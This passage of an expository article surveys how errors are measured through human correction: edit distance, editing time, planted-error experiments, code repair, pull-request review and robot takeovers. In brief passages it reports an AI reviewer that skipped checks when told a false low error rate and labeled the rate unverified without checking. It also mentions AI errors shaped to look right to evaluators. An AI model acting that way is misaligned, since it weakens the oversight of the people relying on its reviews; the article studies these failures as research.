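| New translation from scratch | 0.61 | 0.88 | 3.4 |
| Raw machine translation | 0.83 | 0.92 | 4.0 |

The similarity score compares short sequences of characters, and a score of 1 means that the reviewers changed nothing. The post-edited machine translation, which came from the same system as the raw output, had the fewest severity points and needed the least change and the least time. For the other three texts, neither the amount of change nor the time spent follows the order of severity points. The raw machine translation had the most severity points, but the reviewers spent longer on the existing human translation and changed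 more of it.

Four averages are too few for a firm conclusion, and the times depend partly on how fast each reviewer works. Still, adding time to edit distance would not have helped to identify the text with the worst errors, because both measures would have pointed to the human translation.

Compared with edit distance, editing time therefore mostly adds information about how difficult the text is to correct, for example because of long sentences, confusing passages or phrases that are hard to reword. An error that makes a text incomprehensible is both severe and difficult to correct, because it puzzles the editor as it would the reader. But when the wrong version reads well, as it does without the "not", difficulty doesn't reflect severity.

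Researchers can't tell from timing data whether an editor overlooked an error or had nothing to correct unless they know in advance where the errors are.

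## Experiments with planted errors

Neither edit distance nor correction time records an error that nobody corrects. To find out how many errors people miss, researchers put known errors into a text or program, have people correct it, and count how many remain.

Without planted errors, researchers can only compare totals before and after correction. For *Beyond Human-Only*, professional linguists post-edited German translations by the top-ranked system of a 2023 contest. They changed 68% of the segments, but the share of segments with an MQM penalty of at least 5 (the weight of one major error) fell only from 26.5% to 23.3%. The researchers had no reliable automatic way to check whether a particular error was gone, so these totals don't give the share of errors that the linguists left uncorrected.

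PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which the researchers knew where the errors were. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so their edit distance was zero. But 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65–75%) failed to deal with the errors adequately, so some must have edited a draft and still left the error in.

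### Thirteen errors in a translation task

The most detailed evidence for translation comes from *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether highlighting suspect words helps post-editors. It involved 42 professional translators working on medical abstracts and social media posts, from English into Italian or Dutch. Six corrected the machine's output in advance, 24 did the main task, and 12 graded the results.

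The 24 translators in the main task worked under four conditions, with three translators per language in each:

- no highlights
- highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed
- highlights from XCOMET, a relative of COMET that also marks where the errors are
- highlights on words about which the translation model was uncertain, meaning that their probability varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the model

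Before creating the highlights, the researchers planted the same 13 critical errors in both languages. They swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms, reversed the meaning of a verb and removed a negation. Removing the negation turned a medical finding of no significant differences into a finding of significant differences.

| Condition | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Editors who restored the negation |
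|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | – | 44% | 3 of 6 |
| Earlier translators' changes | 65% | 63% | 2 of 6 |
| XCOMET | 62% | 60% | 3 of 6 |
| Model uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 2 of 6 |

Without highlights, the translators left more than half of the critical errors uncorrected. Highlights raised the share corrected by 16 to 19 percentage points, which Sarti and colleagues report as 16–20%. Most of the translators still said that highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

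They may have been partly right, because the gain didn't depend much on whether the highlights marked the planted errors. The uncertainty highlights marked all of them, but editors corrected no more of them than with the XCOMET highlights, which missed over a third. Editors who saw the earlier translators' changes corrected one corrupted acronym more than half the time, although no highlight marked it in either language, while nobody without highlights corrected it. Highlights may have made people more careful, or these editors may have been better at spotting acronyms.

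With six editors and 13 errors, each condition provides only 78 chances to correct an error. Even if these were independent, the margin of error on a 16-point gap would be about 15 points either way. They aren't, because some editors are more careful than others and some errors are harder to spot. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) reports that an apparent improvement in AI code review disappeared after allowing for such clustering. Kwon had only eight test cases, and the statistical test required at least six of them to differ, all in the same direction.

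In the translation study, the average correction rate was higher with highlights for 11 of the 13 errors, so the highlights probably helped. The missing negation was one of the two exceptions. Half of the editors without highlights restored it, compared with seven of the 18 who had highlights, although two of the three kinds of highlight marked it in both languages.

### The same output, different distances

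The highlights also led Italian translators to edit more, changing 12–16% of the text instead of 5%, and Dutch translators to edit less, changing 9–11% instead of 14%. The machine's output was the same in every condition, so these differences in edit distance come from the interface and the editors.

Afterwards, the graders marked the errors left in 148 of the segments. The table compares the number of major errors with the amount of editing.

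| Condition | Italian: text changed | Italian: major errors | Dutch: text changed | Dutch: major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-editing | – | 55 | – | 39 |
| No highlights | 5% | 19 | 14% | 24 |
| Earlier translators' changes | 12% | 6 | 10% | 32 |
| XCOMET | 16% | 28 | 9% | 30 |
| Model uncertainty | 13% | 42 | 11% | 18 |

The Italian translators who saw uncertainty highlights edited more than twice as much as those without highlights, but left more than twice as many major errors. Each figure comes from only three translators, so personal differences may explain much of this. Even so, the larger edit distance does not show that the original was worse or that the final text was better.

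Editing time was also hard to interpret. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators given highlights were slower with them on medical abstracts, but two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts. A statistical model that included which translator edited which segment explained 93% of the variation in editing time. Without that information, the model explained only 41%, even though it still included the text's length, language and type, the highlighting and an automatic quality score. Some of the 52-point drop may reflect differences in how hard the segments were to correct, not just differences between translators.

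### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

Sarti and colleagues did not control how reliable the translators believed the machine to be. Lijo controlled this belief in an experiment with an AI reviewer, to test the prediction that over-trust leads to less checking and more missed errors.

The reviewer, a Claude model, received 40 short briefs, each containing nine financial figures about three companies. Another Claude model had written the briefs, and Lijo had put one wrong figure into each of 12 of them, such as a number with two digits swapped or one from an earlier period. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. It reviewed the briefs twice, once with instructions that gave the true error rate of 30% and once with instructions that gave a false rate of 3%.

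| | Told 30% (true) | Told 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Average lookups per brief | 9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong figures corrected | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Briefs with an escaped error | 0% | 22.5% |
| Checking, minutes per brief | 27 | 6 |
| Cost of escaped errors, minutes per brief | 0 | 135 |

When the reviewer believed that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, it looked up seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. In 29 of the 40 reviews it looked up nothing. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through only because it had not looked.

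Lijo also added an instruction to treat the stated error rate as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labeled the rate unverified but checked nothing. Errors escaped in 17.5% of briefs.

As the theory predicts, the same drafts would score far better on either kind of measure, because the number of corrections fell by three-quarters and the checking time by almost four-fifths. People may react less strongly, since the experiment used one model and its instructions specified the costs it followed.

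### Errors that people choose to leave

People sometimes notice an error and leave it uncorrected. *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) tested a program that turns sketches into animations. The program proposes which lines belong to each object and then how each object should move. At both steps, users can accept the proposal, correct it by hand or ask for a new one.

Eight participants saw 32 proposals and accepted 27 immediately. In interviews, they said they had knowingly accepted some imperfect proposals because a better version wasn't worth the wait, or because they expected the final animation to smooth out the flaw. Movement paths that participants accepted immediately took a median of 37 seconds, compared with 93 seconds for the four they corrected or regenerated.

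Trinh and colleagues didn't plant the flaws, so nobody knows how many of the 27 accepted proposals contained one. An edit distance of zero can mean that the output was correct or that the user missed an error. The interviews suggest a third explanation, that the user saw the flaw and judged it harmless enough to leave. In that case, the low score may fairly reflect the flaw's severity. This explanation is less likely when the planted error would clearly matter to the user, which is a reason to plant critical errors instead of matters of taste.

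### Planted bugs in code review

For code, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems, from misleading comments to faulty logic, in 12 short programs. They collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Some developers worked without help, some started from a review by ChatGPT, and others started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

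Developers without help found a median of 50% of the problems, and so did those with ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT had found 42% on average, and developers who started from its comments concentrated on the same lines and added little. Those given a complete list of the problems usually reported everything on it. Review time did not differ significantly between the three groups, so it did not show whether developers had missed half of the problems or none.

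The ChatGPT reviews came from GPT-4, and newer models miss far fewer planted bugs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers accepted about 1% of faulty programs but rejected 14–16% of correct ones. If 10 of every 100 programs were faulty, a reviewer with a 16% false-alarm rate would reject about 10 faulty programs and 14 correct ones.

An experiment needs clean outputs as well as planted errors. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with both, in which eight AI models reviewed scientific code. Each model caught 31 to 46 of 47 planted defects and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of 69 harmless changes. The three models that caught the most defects also raised the most false alarms, so a reviewer's catch rate alone would be misleading.

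### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Catch rates depend heavily on the kind of error planted. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that ends one step too early. For bugs that broke a profession's conventions, such as how insurers count days when calculating a partial premium, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. Lijo's reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures copied from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44–67% of the other kinds of planted error.

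Omissions may be especially hard to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions.

People may also treat planted errors differently from natural ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 programming students whose AI assistant gave them faulty code. Some of the code was wrong because the student's request was unclear or incomplete. Other code was correct until the researchers' software added a small bug. When the bug was planted, students edited the code directly more often, and their next attempt succeeded more often. A catch rate based on small errors in otherwise correct work would therefore probably overstate how well people handle a misunderstood task. It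 may also overstate how well they catch errors from systems trained to look right to evaluators, because those errors could be harder to notice than any a researcher invents.

### Adjusting a score for escaped errors

If the planted errors are reasonably similar to the real ones, the share that people correct can be used to estimate how many errors there were:

estimated errors = real errors found / share of planted errors found

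In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 research papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Dividing 263 by 0.6 gives an estimate of about 438 mistakes, or seven per paper instead of four. False alarms have to be removed before dividing, as they were here, or the division will inflate them too.

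By the same reasoning, the translators in *QE4PE* who worked without highlights missed about 1.3 critical errors for each one they corrected (56/44), and those who worked with highlights missed 0.6 to 0.7. These ratios assume that real critical errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

Edit distance is harder to adjust because it mixes serious corrections with minor ones and over-editing. The machine's output was the same in all four conditions of *QE4PE*, so dividing the whole distance by the correction rate should give similar results if the method works. For Dutch, it instead widens the gap, raising the distance from 14% to 32% without highlights and from 9–11% to 15–18% with them. The correction rates combine both languages and cover only critical errors, so they are of little use for adjusting the rest of the editing. It makes more sense to adjust the number of corrected errors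 separately for each grade of severity, and to use clean passages to measure how much people change when nothing is wrong.

A process measure needs an addition instead of a division:

adjusted cost = correction time + escaped errors per output × cost of an escaped error

In Lijo's experiment, this gives 27 minutes per brief for the reviewer that knew the true error rate and about 141 for the one that didn't, which reverses the ranking by checking time. The result depends on the assumed 10 hours per escaped error. If that time is unknown, one can calculate the value at which the two reviewers' totals would be equal. The over-trusting reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and let through 0.225 more errors, so the totals would be equal at roughly 95 minutes per error (21/0.225). Less checking was worthwhile only if sorting out a wrong figure later would take less time than that.

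## Code studies of fix size, repair time and rework

A corrected program leaves less room for disagreement than a corrected translation, because anyone can run it and see whether it works. Programmers do this with tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The share of tests that a faulty program fails also roughly measures how wrong it is.

### Repairing generated code

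Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, examined 557 faulty programs that six language models had written for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. The models date from 2022 and 2023. The researchers compared each faulty program with a correct one in three ways:

- Levenshtein distance
- Jaccard similarity, the number of different items (such as names and symbols) that the two programs share, divided by the number that occur in either
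- CodeBERTScore, which uses a language model to compare what the two pieces of code mean, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical)

One program was supposed to report whether a number is even and at least 8. The model wrote the first of these lines instead of the second:

```
return n <= 8 and n % 2 == 0
return n >= 8 and n % 2 == 0
```

The Levenshtein distance is 1 character. The two lines have nine distinct items each and share eight of the ten that appear in either, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.8. The program gives the wrong answer for every even number except 8, although both scores make it look almost right.

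Most repairs were much larger. The median Levenshtein distance was around 100 or more for every model. The median CodeBERTScore was about 0.2 for every model except GPT-3.5, where it was 0.05.

Some of that distance comes from differences in approach rather than errors. HumanEval has one reference solution per task, and in 17 cases the model had started on a different approach that could also have worked. For example, a model might process a list with a single expression where the reference uses a loop. Changing such a program to match the reference would discard a workable approach, so one of the researchers wrote a correct program that followed the model's approach, and the team measured the distance to that.

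The other 540 programs were still compared with the reference, so their scores are more like TER than HTER. In one task, the program has to add up the squares of the odd numbers in a list, ignoring negative numbers and decimals. One model's program lacked only the check for decimals. A programmer could add it by inserting 22 characters, but the distance to the reference is roughly twice that because the reference also uses different variable names and orders the conditions differently.

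The size of a fix was also a poor guide to how many tests a program failed. Programs that lacked several steps needed a median of 108 edits but often passed some of the tests. Programs that used an undefined name usually crashed and failed all of them, though that mistake may take only a few characters to fix. The crash isn't necessarily more severe, because it is obvious the first time somebody runs the program. Code that works for some inputs can go into use before anyone notices that it fails on others. One program, for instance, split a text at its spaces but ignored the instruction to split at commas if there were no spaces.

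GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved the most tasks, but their faulty programs had larger median distances than those of the other models. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models make larger errors when they fail. Another likely reason is that they failed only the harder tasks, which tend to have longer solutions and so more code to edit. If so, the average distance over faulty programs can rise when a model improves.

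Tests can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues checked by hand and found 19 faulty programs that had passed every test, including one that converted numbers to another base but returned an empty string for zero. OpenAI notes that tests from real software projects can also be too strict, because they were written to check one specific change. A program that solves the problem another way may then fail.

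### Different repairs of the same program

Zhang and colleagues tested their repair tool Clef on faulty contest programs whose programmers had later submitted a correct version, which Clef did not see. Averaged over six contest problems, Clef repaired half of the programs, and 40.6% of its repairs were closer to the faulty program than the programmer's own correction was. That share ranged from 7% to 60% across the problems.

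In one problem, each bacterium in a box splits in two every night, and the task is to find how many you have to put in to end up with exactly x. The answer is the number of ones when x is written in binary. A contestant's program had the right idea but used an `if`, which runs once, where it needed a `while`, which repeats. Clef changed the `if` to a `while`, which gave a tree edit distance of 1. The contestant's own correction of the same error had a distance of 6, so the difference reflects only who repaired it.

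Clef's repairs were not always the smallest possible either. In another entry for the same problem, changing one number in a condition would have been enough, but Clef's repair had a distance of 2.

Some language models change far more of a program than they need to. *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez, 2025) tested how well two older OpenAI models corrected first-year students' answers to five programming problems. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected programs passed the tests 94–100% of the time, depending on the problem, but the number of character edits averaged 54–70% of the program's length. On one problem, the model also judged about 35 of 47 working programs to be faulty. It was told to supply a corrected version of any program it judged faulty, so some of the distance probably comes from rewriting code that had no error.

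### One duplicated line

A famous bug in Apple's software shows how severe an error can be when the fix is tiny. When a phone or computer opens an encrypted connection to a website, it checks a digital signature to make sure that the site is genuine. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a blog post, shows the part of Apple's code responsible for this check. In simplified form, it worked like this:

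```
if (this step reports an error)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
check the signature
fail:
    return the error code
```

In C, an `if` without braces controls only the next statement. The first `goto fail` therefore runs only after an error, but the second always runs, despite its indentation. It jumps past the signature check to the end of the function, which returns the error code of the last step it ran. That step had succeeded, so the code meant "no error", and the device accepted the connection.

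Deleting one of the two identical lines repairs the bug, a change of one statement, or ten characters excluding indentation. Before the fix, according to the blog post *Goto Fail* (2014), an attacker between a user and a website could read all the encrypted traffic under certain conditions. Apple (2014) warned that such an attacker might also change the data.

Apple released the fix for iPhones on 21 February 2014. *Finding More Than One Worm in the Apple* dates the bug to iOS 6.0 in September 2012, so it went undiscovered for about 17 months. Genuine websites worked normally, so users had no reason to complain. The article also argues that a unit test, which checks one small part of a program, could have caught the bug. But the test would have needed a false signature, because tests of successful connections would all have passed.

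Even the bug's official severity depends on the scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-1266* (2014), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives two scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Version 2 rates the bug 5.8 (medium), and version 3 rates it 7.4 (high).

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready

A software project's maintainers usually require more of a change than passing the tests. A developer submits the change as a pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code or ask for improvements. The work the change still needs before it can be merged is a process measure of how far it falls short.

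For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and would not have merged any of them as they stood. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish each one, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. These averages imply about 48 minutes for those that failed.

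| | Passed the tests (4) | Failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |
| Estimated minutes to finish | 26 | 48 |

The original developers took 1.3 hours per task on average, so even a change that passed the tests needed about a third of that time to fix. The estimates are rough, and only four pull requests in the sample had passed.

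The working changes took less time to finish than the broken ones, but still more than half as long, because most of them had the same gaps in tests, documentation and formatting. Finishing time therefore separates the two groups less sharply than a user would, since a user may never notice missing documentation but would find a change without its core function useless.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, without being told which changes were AI-written. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI by 0.68. After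 this adjustment, maintainers would still have declined to merge roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

A maintainer's request for more work is weak evidence of a serious error. Maintainers considered the human changes 90% ready on average and rated about 85% of them at least 80% complete, so many of the rejections must have been over small matters.

An acceptance rate can also stay almost the same while failures become less severe. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus's unsuccessful changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality, which METR ranks as the least serious reason for rejection. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. None of the models had a chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human developer would.

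### Twice the output, less review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

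Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company's total number of pull requests had tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues then compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging and received about 9% more comments, but they did not go through more rounds of review. He and colleagues infer that overstretched reviewers caused the delay, since buggier code would have needed more rounds. That can't be the whole explanation, because both kinds of pull request had to wait for the same reviewers. He and colleagues acknowledge that the AI-written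 pull requests may also have been more complex in ways that their size doesn't show.

Less thorough review also occurs at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses pull requests from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes that used AI and to 46% for other changes. A manager who used comment counts to measure errors would conclude that the code had improved greatly, but reviewers may have read it less carefully.

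### Repair time and severity labels

If process measures tracked severity, bugs labeled high-severity should take longer to repair. METR's estimates of 26 and 48 minutes fit this prediction, but they compare only two broad groups. The 2026 study sorted rejections roughly by seriousness but did not report how long each kind would take to fix.

Records of when a bug was reported and closed are hard to use for this purpose because they mix working time with waiting time. Teams usually fix urgent bugs first, so a severe bug may be closed within a day, while a trivial one that nobody thinks is worth fixing stays open for a year. The duplicated line in Apple's code went undiscovered for 17 months and takes a minute to delete. Those figures reflect how well hidden and how simple the bug was, but they don't measure what an attacker could do with it.

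Working time is also becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) found its records of time per task unreliable for developers who used several AI agents at once. If a developer starts one agent on a repair and checks another's work while waiting, it isn't clear how much of that time to count toward the repair.

### What a revert rate misses

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because the earlier one caused problems. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while output doubled. This is somewhat reassuring, because much more obviously broken code would probably have raised that share.

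But the share of reverts can fall while their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, a developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Suppose a team used to make 100 changes a month, including 2 reverts. It would now make 180, including 2.8 reverts. The revert rate falls from 2% to 1.6%, but the team undoes 40% more changes. If each faulty change does the same harm while it is in use, the number of reverts matters more to users than the share.

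He and colleagues also report that AI-written pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the June 2025 announcement. This result concerns how often the AI-written changes undid earlier work, not how often someone later undid them.

The rate also depends on whether anyone finds the fault and on what they do about it:

revert rate ≈ share of changes with a fault × chance that somebody finds it × chance that the team undoes the change instead of patching it

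If 10% of changes have a fault, people find half of the faults, and teams revert a fifth of the changes with a known fault, the revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 20% but people find only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%, although undiscovered faults have tripled from 5 to 15 per 100 changes. Such a combination is more plausible when review is thinner, because fewer people know the code well enough to notice a fault.

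Patching a faulty change is often more sensible than reverting it, especially if other code now depends on it. Apple's bug could be fixed by deleting one line, and there was little reason to undo everything that arrived with that line. A revert rate would not have counted that repair. It also gives a revert for a misplaced button the same weight as one for a security hole. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and problems with later maintenance, and they conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

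### Errors and changed requirements

Counting later patches as well as reverts would catch more errors, but it would also include changes that don't correct errors. Suppose an online shop wants to offer free delivery on orders over £50, but a programmer types 500 by mistake and somebody removes the extra zero the next week. At another shop, the programmer enters 50 correctly, but the owner later lowers the limit to £40. Both changes alter one number and take a few minutes, so edit distance and repair time can't be used to distinguish the correction from the change in policy.

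A test based on the original request can distinguish the two follow-ups. An order of £60 should have free delivery. The first shop's original code fails that test, so its follow-up is rework caused by an error. The second shop's original code passes, so its follow-up is a response to a changed requirement. Translation has no close equivalent to this check, but the check works only if somebody kept the request and it was clear enough to test.

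He and colleagues had no such requests to work from, so they checked whether the developer behind each merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository (a store of related code) within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after others, from a base rate of 45.5%. The same developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, and the difference between the two increases was well within what chance could produce. The extra bug fixes therefore seem to reflect more activity in general rather than a greater need to repair AI-written code.

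This comparison is better than a simple count of follow-up fixes, but still coarse. The researchers identified fixes mainly from pull request titles and couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. They also counted only fixes that the original author made at most two weeks after the change, so they would have missed a colleague's repair or a fault that surfaced a month later.

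Over the longer term, the number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, while new features per developer grew 2.1-fold. The new code may have contained more bugs, or AI may have made it easy to clear a backlog of old ones, in which case the extra fixes are a sign of improvement. He and colleagues couldn't decide between these explanations without the company's bug reports, which would show when each bug first appeared.

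Some follow-up work fits neither category. If the shop never said whether the £50 included tax, the programmer had to guess, and the owner may not notice the omission until a customer complains. Whether the guess counts as an error depends on how much the programmer should have asked, which a record of the later edit can't show.

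## Robot studies of corrections and takeovers

People usually correct a translation or a program after the machine has finished it, so they can compare the two versions. A robot needs correcting while it moves. Once someone pushes its arm aside or takes the steering wheel, the robot doesn't complete its planned movement, so nobody sees what the error would have caused.

A person next to a robot arm can intervene by pushing it onto a better path. A remote operator can steer a robot with a controller or mark a point on a map for it to drive to. A test driver can take over a self-driving car.

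### From a push to a path

For a robot arm, the outcome measure is the distance between the planned path and the corrected one. But a push lasts only a moment, so someone has to estimate the rest of the corrected path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe a path as a series of points and estimate the path the person wants with this formula:

corrected path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × U

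U contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros for all other moments. The number μ sets how far a given force moves the path. The matrix A links each point to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly while its start and end stay fixed. The distance between the paths is the sum of the squared distances between matching points.

In a path of five points, with μ = 1 and a simple version of A, a push of one unit at the middle point moves the three inner points by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.5² + 1² + 0.5² = 1.5. The same push at the second point moves them by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which gives a distance of 0.875. A push twice as hard at the middle point gives a distance of 6.

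This blurs the line between outcome and process measures, because the corrected path is itself an estimate based on the force of the push.

The usual process measures are the number of corrections, the total force, the duration of contact and the share of time under human control:

intervention rate = control steps under human control / all control steps

The number of takeovers and the intervention rate can show different amounts of improvement. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how robots can learn from takeovers, trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. With an existing training method, the supervisor took over 36 times and controlled the robot for 25.2% of the steps. With the new method, the supervisor took over 17 times and controlled it for 18.1% of the steps. The number of takeovers fell by 53%, but the intervention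 rate fell by only 28%. If the two training runs were equally long, the average takeover lasted about 50% longer with the new method.

The force needed for a correction depends on the robot's settings as well as on the error. Many robot arms behave like a spring attached to the planned path, so holding the arm away from that path takes a force equal to stiffness × distance. If an engineer doubles the stiffness, the same correction takes twice the force.

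### The same error with different effort

Losey and colleagues tested whether a robot that learns from pushes needs less correcting. Ten people worked with a robot arm that made a different mistake in each of three tasks. It carried a cup at an angle that would spill the contents, so high that the cup might break if dropped, or over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the robot's planned path and the right one, and asked them to correct the robot with as little interaction as possible.

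Each participant used two versions of the robot. One gave way to a push and then returned to its planned path. The other used the push to revise its goals and replan the rest of the movement. For example, if a push brought the cup closer to the table, this version gave more weight to staying close to the table.

The learning robot needed significantly less force and contact time, and its movements came closer to the desired ones. Participants also found it less work, rating it an average of 5.10 on a seven-point scale where higher meant less effort, compared with 1.25 for the other robot.

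Both versions began each task with the same error, so the difference in effort came from how they responded to being pushed. A robot that doesn't learn may therefore need more pushing to lower a cup by a few centimetres than a learning robot does to keep coffee away from a laptop. Comparing errors by effort works only if the robots respond to correction in the same way.

Losey and colleagues ran a second experiment on accidental changes. Someone who pushes the arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup, even though its angle was already fine. The tilt adds to the distance between the paths, much as over-editing adds to an edit distance. They compared a robot that learned from everything a push changed with one that learned only from whatever changed most.

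In a simulation with a person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves by mistake, the first robot needed correcting during 5.24 time steps on average and the second during 3.56. With 12 real participants, the measures of effort (force and contact time) did not differ significantly between the robots, although the second robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction. The second robot also learned the task better when both the angle and the height of the cup were wrong, but it learned the height less accurately when only the height was wrong.

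### What the size of a push reveals

A person may push harder when the robot is further from the right path, so the size of the push may reflect the size of the error. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) argues that robots should ignore the size of the push because people find it hard to get right.

The difficulty grows as the robot improves. Suppose that an arm is 10 cm too high. A push that lowers it by anything up to 20 cm leaves it closer to the right height than before. When it is only 1 cm too high, a push that lowers it by more than 2 cm makes the error larger. In general, for an error of size d, a correction of size a helps only if

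0 < a < 2d

As the error gets smaller, so does the range of push sizes that would help, but any downward push is still in the right direction. Jin and colleagues' method therefore uses only the direction. After each correction, the robot rules out every set of goals under which a push in that direction would have made its movement worse.

In a pendulum simulation, an older method that also used the size of the corrections came close to the right movement, then moved away from it after about 30 corrections. Making the corrections a fifth smaller prevented this, but even smaller ones slowed the learning.

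Seventeen people then taught a simulated robot arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) to fly through a gate. They played five rounds of each game with each method.

| | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: successful rounds | 98% | 80% |
| Robot arm: corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
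| Quadrotor: corrections per successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 |

Participants set the size of a correction by how long they held down a key, which may be harder to judge than a push on a real arm. The two methods also differ in how they update the robot's goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring correction size.

Jin and colleagues studied how robots learn and did not measure harm, but their argument gives a reason not to treat the size of a push as a grade of severity: people may overreact to a small error and push too hard. Even a perfectly judged push reflects only how far the arm was from the right path. Moving a cup by 5 cm might keep coffee off a laptop or merely suit somebody's taste.

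### When people take over

Whether someone intervenes might be more informative than how hard they push. To find out when people intervene, Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. They watched it on a screen and could take over with a handheld controller. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

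The researchers also trained a reference program for each task, which estimated how close the robot was to success from any position. They could then calculate the robot's recent progress:

progress = value of the current position − value of the position k steps earlier

The estimated quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not the participant intervened. But takeovers tended to follow periods when progress had levelled off or reversed. This may be partly because participants were supposed to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress.

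If people mainly intervene when the robot stalls, the number of interventions is a poor measure of severity. The count would include a takeover from an arm hovering harmlessly above a can, but not a glass that the arm knocked off the table before anyone could react.

Stalled progress was also far from a complete explanation. On held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of the steps with an intervention, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged had one. A rule based on the quality of the latest action did worse, at 45% and 11%.

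The corrections were often poor. According to the reference program, the participant's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. After a typical human action, reaching the goal would take about three times as many steps as after the best action. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when it started. The robot's original path could therefore be far from the corrected one even when the original was better.

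These figures depend on the reference program, which may score an unfamiliar approach too low, such as grasping an object from the other side. The controls were also simplified, so participants might do better with a real arm. But the 51.8% is close to half, so a takeover alone is weak evidence that the robot's next action would have been wrong.

### Novices and experts

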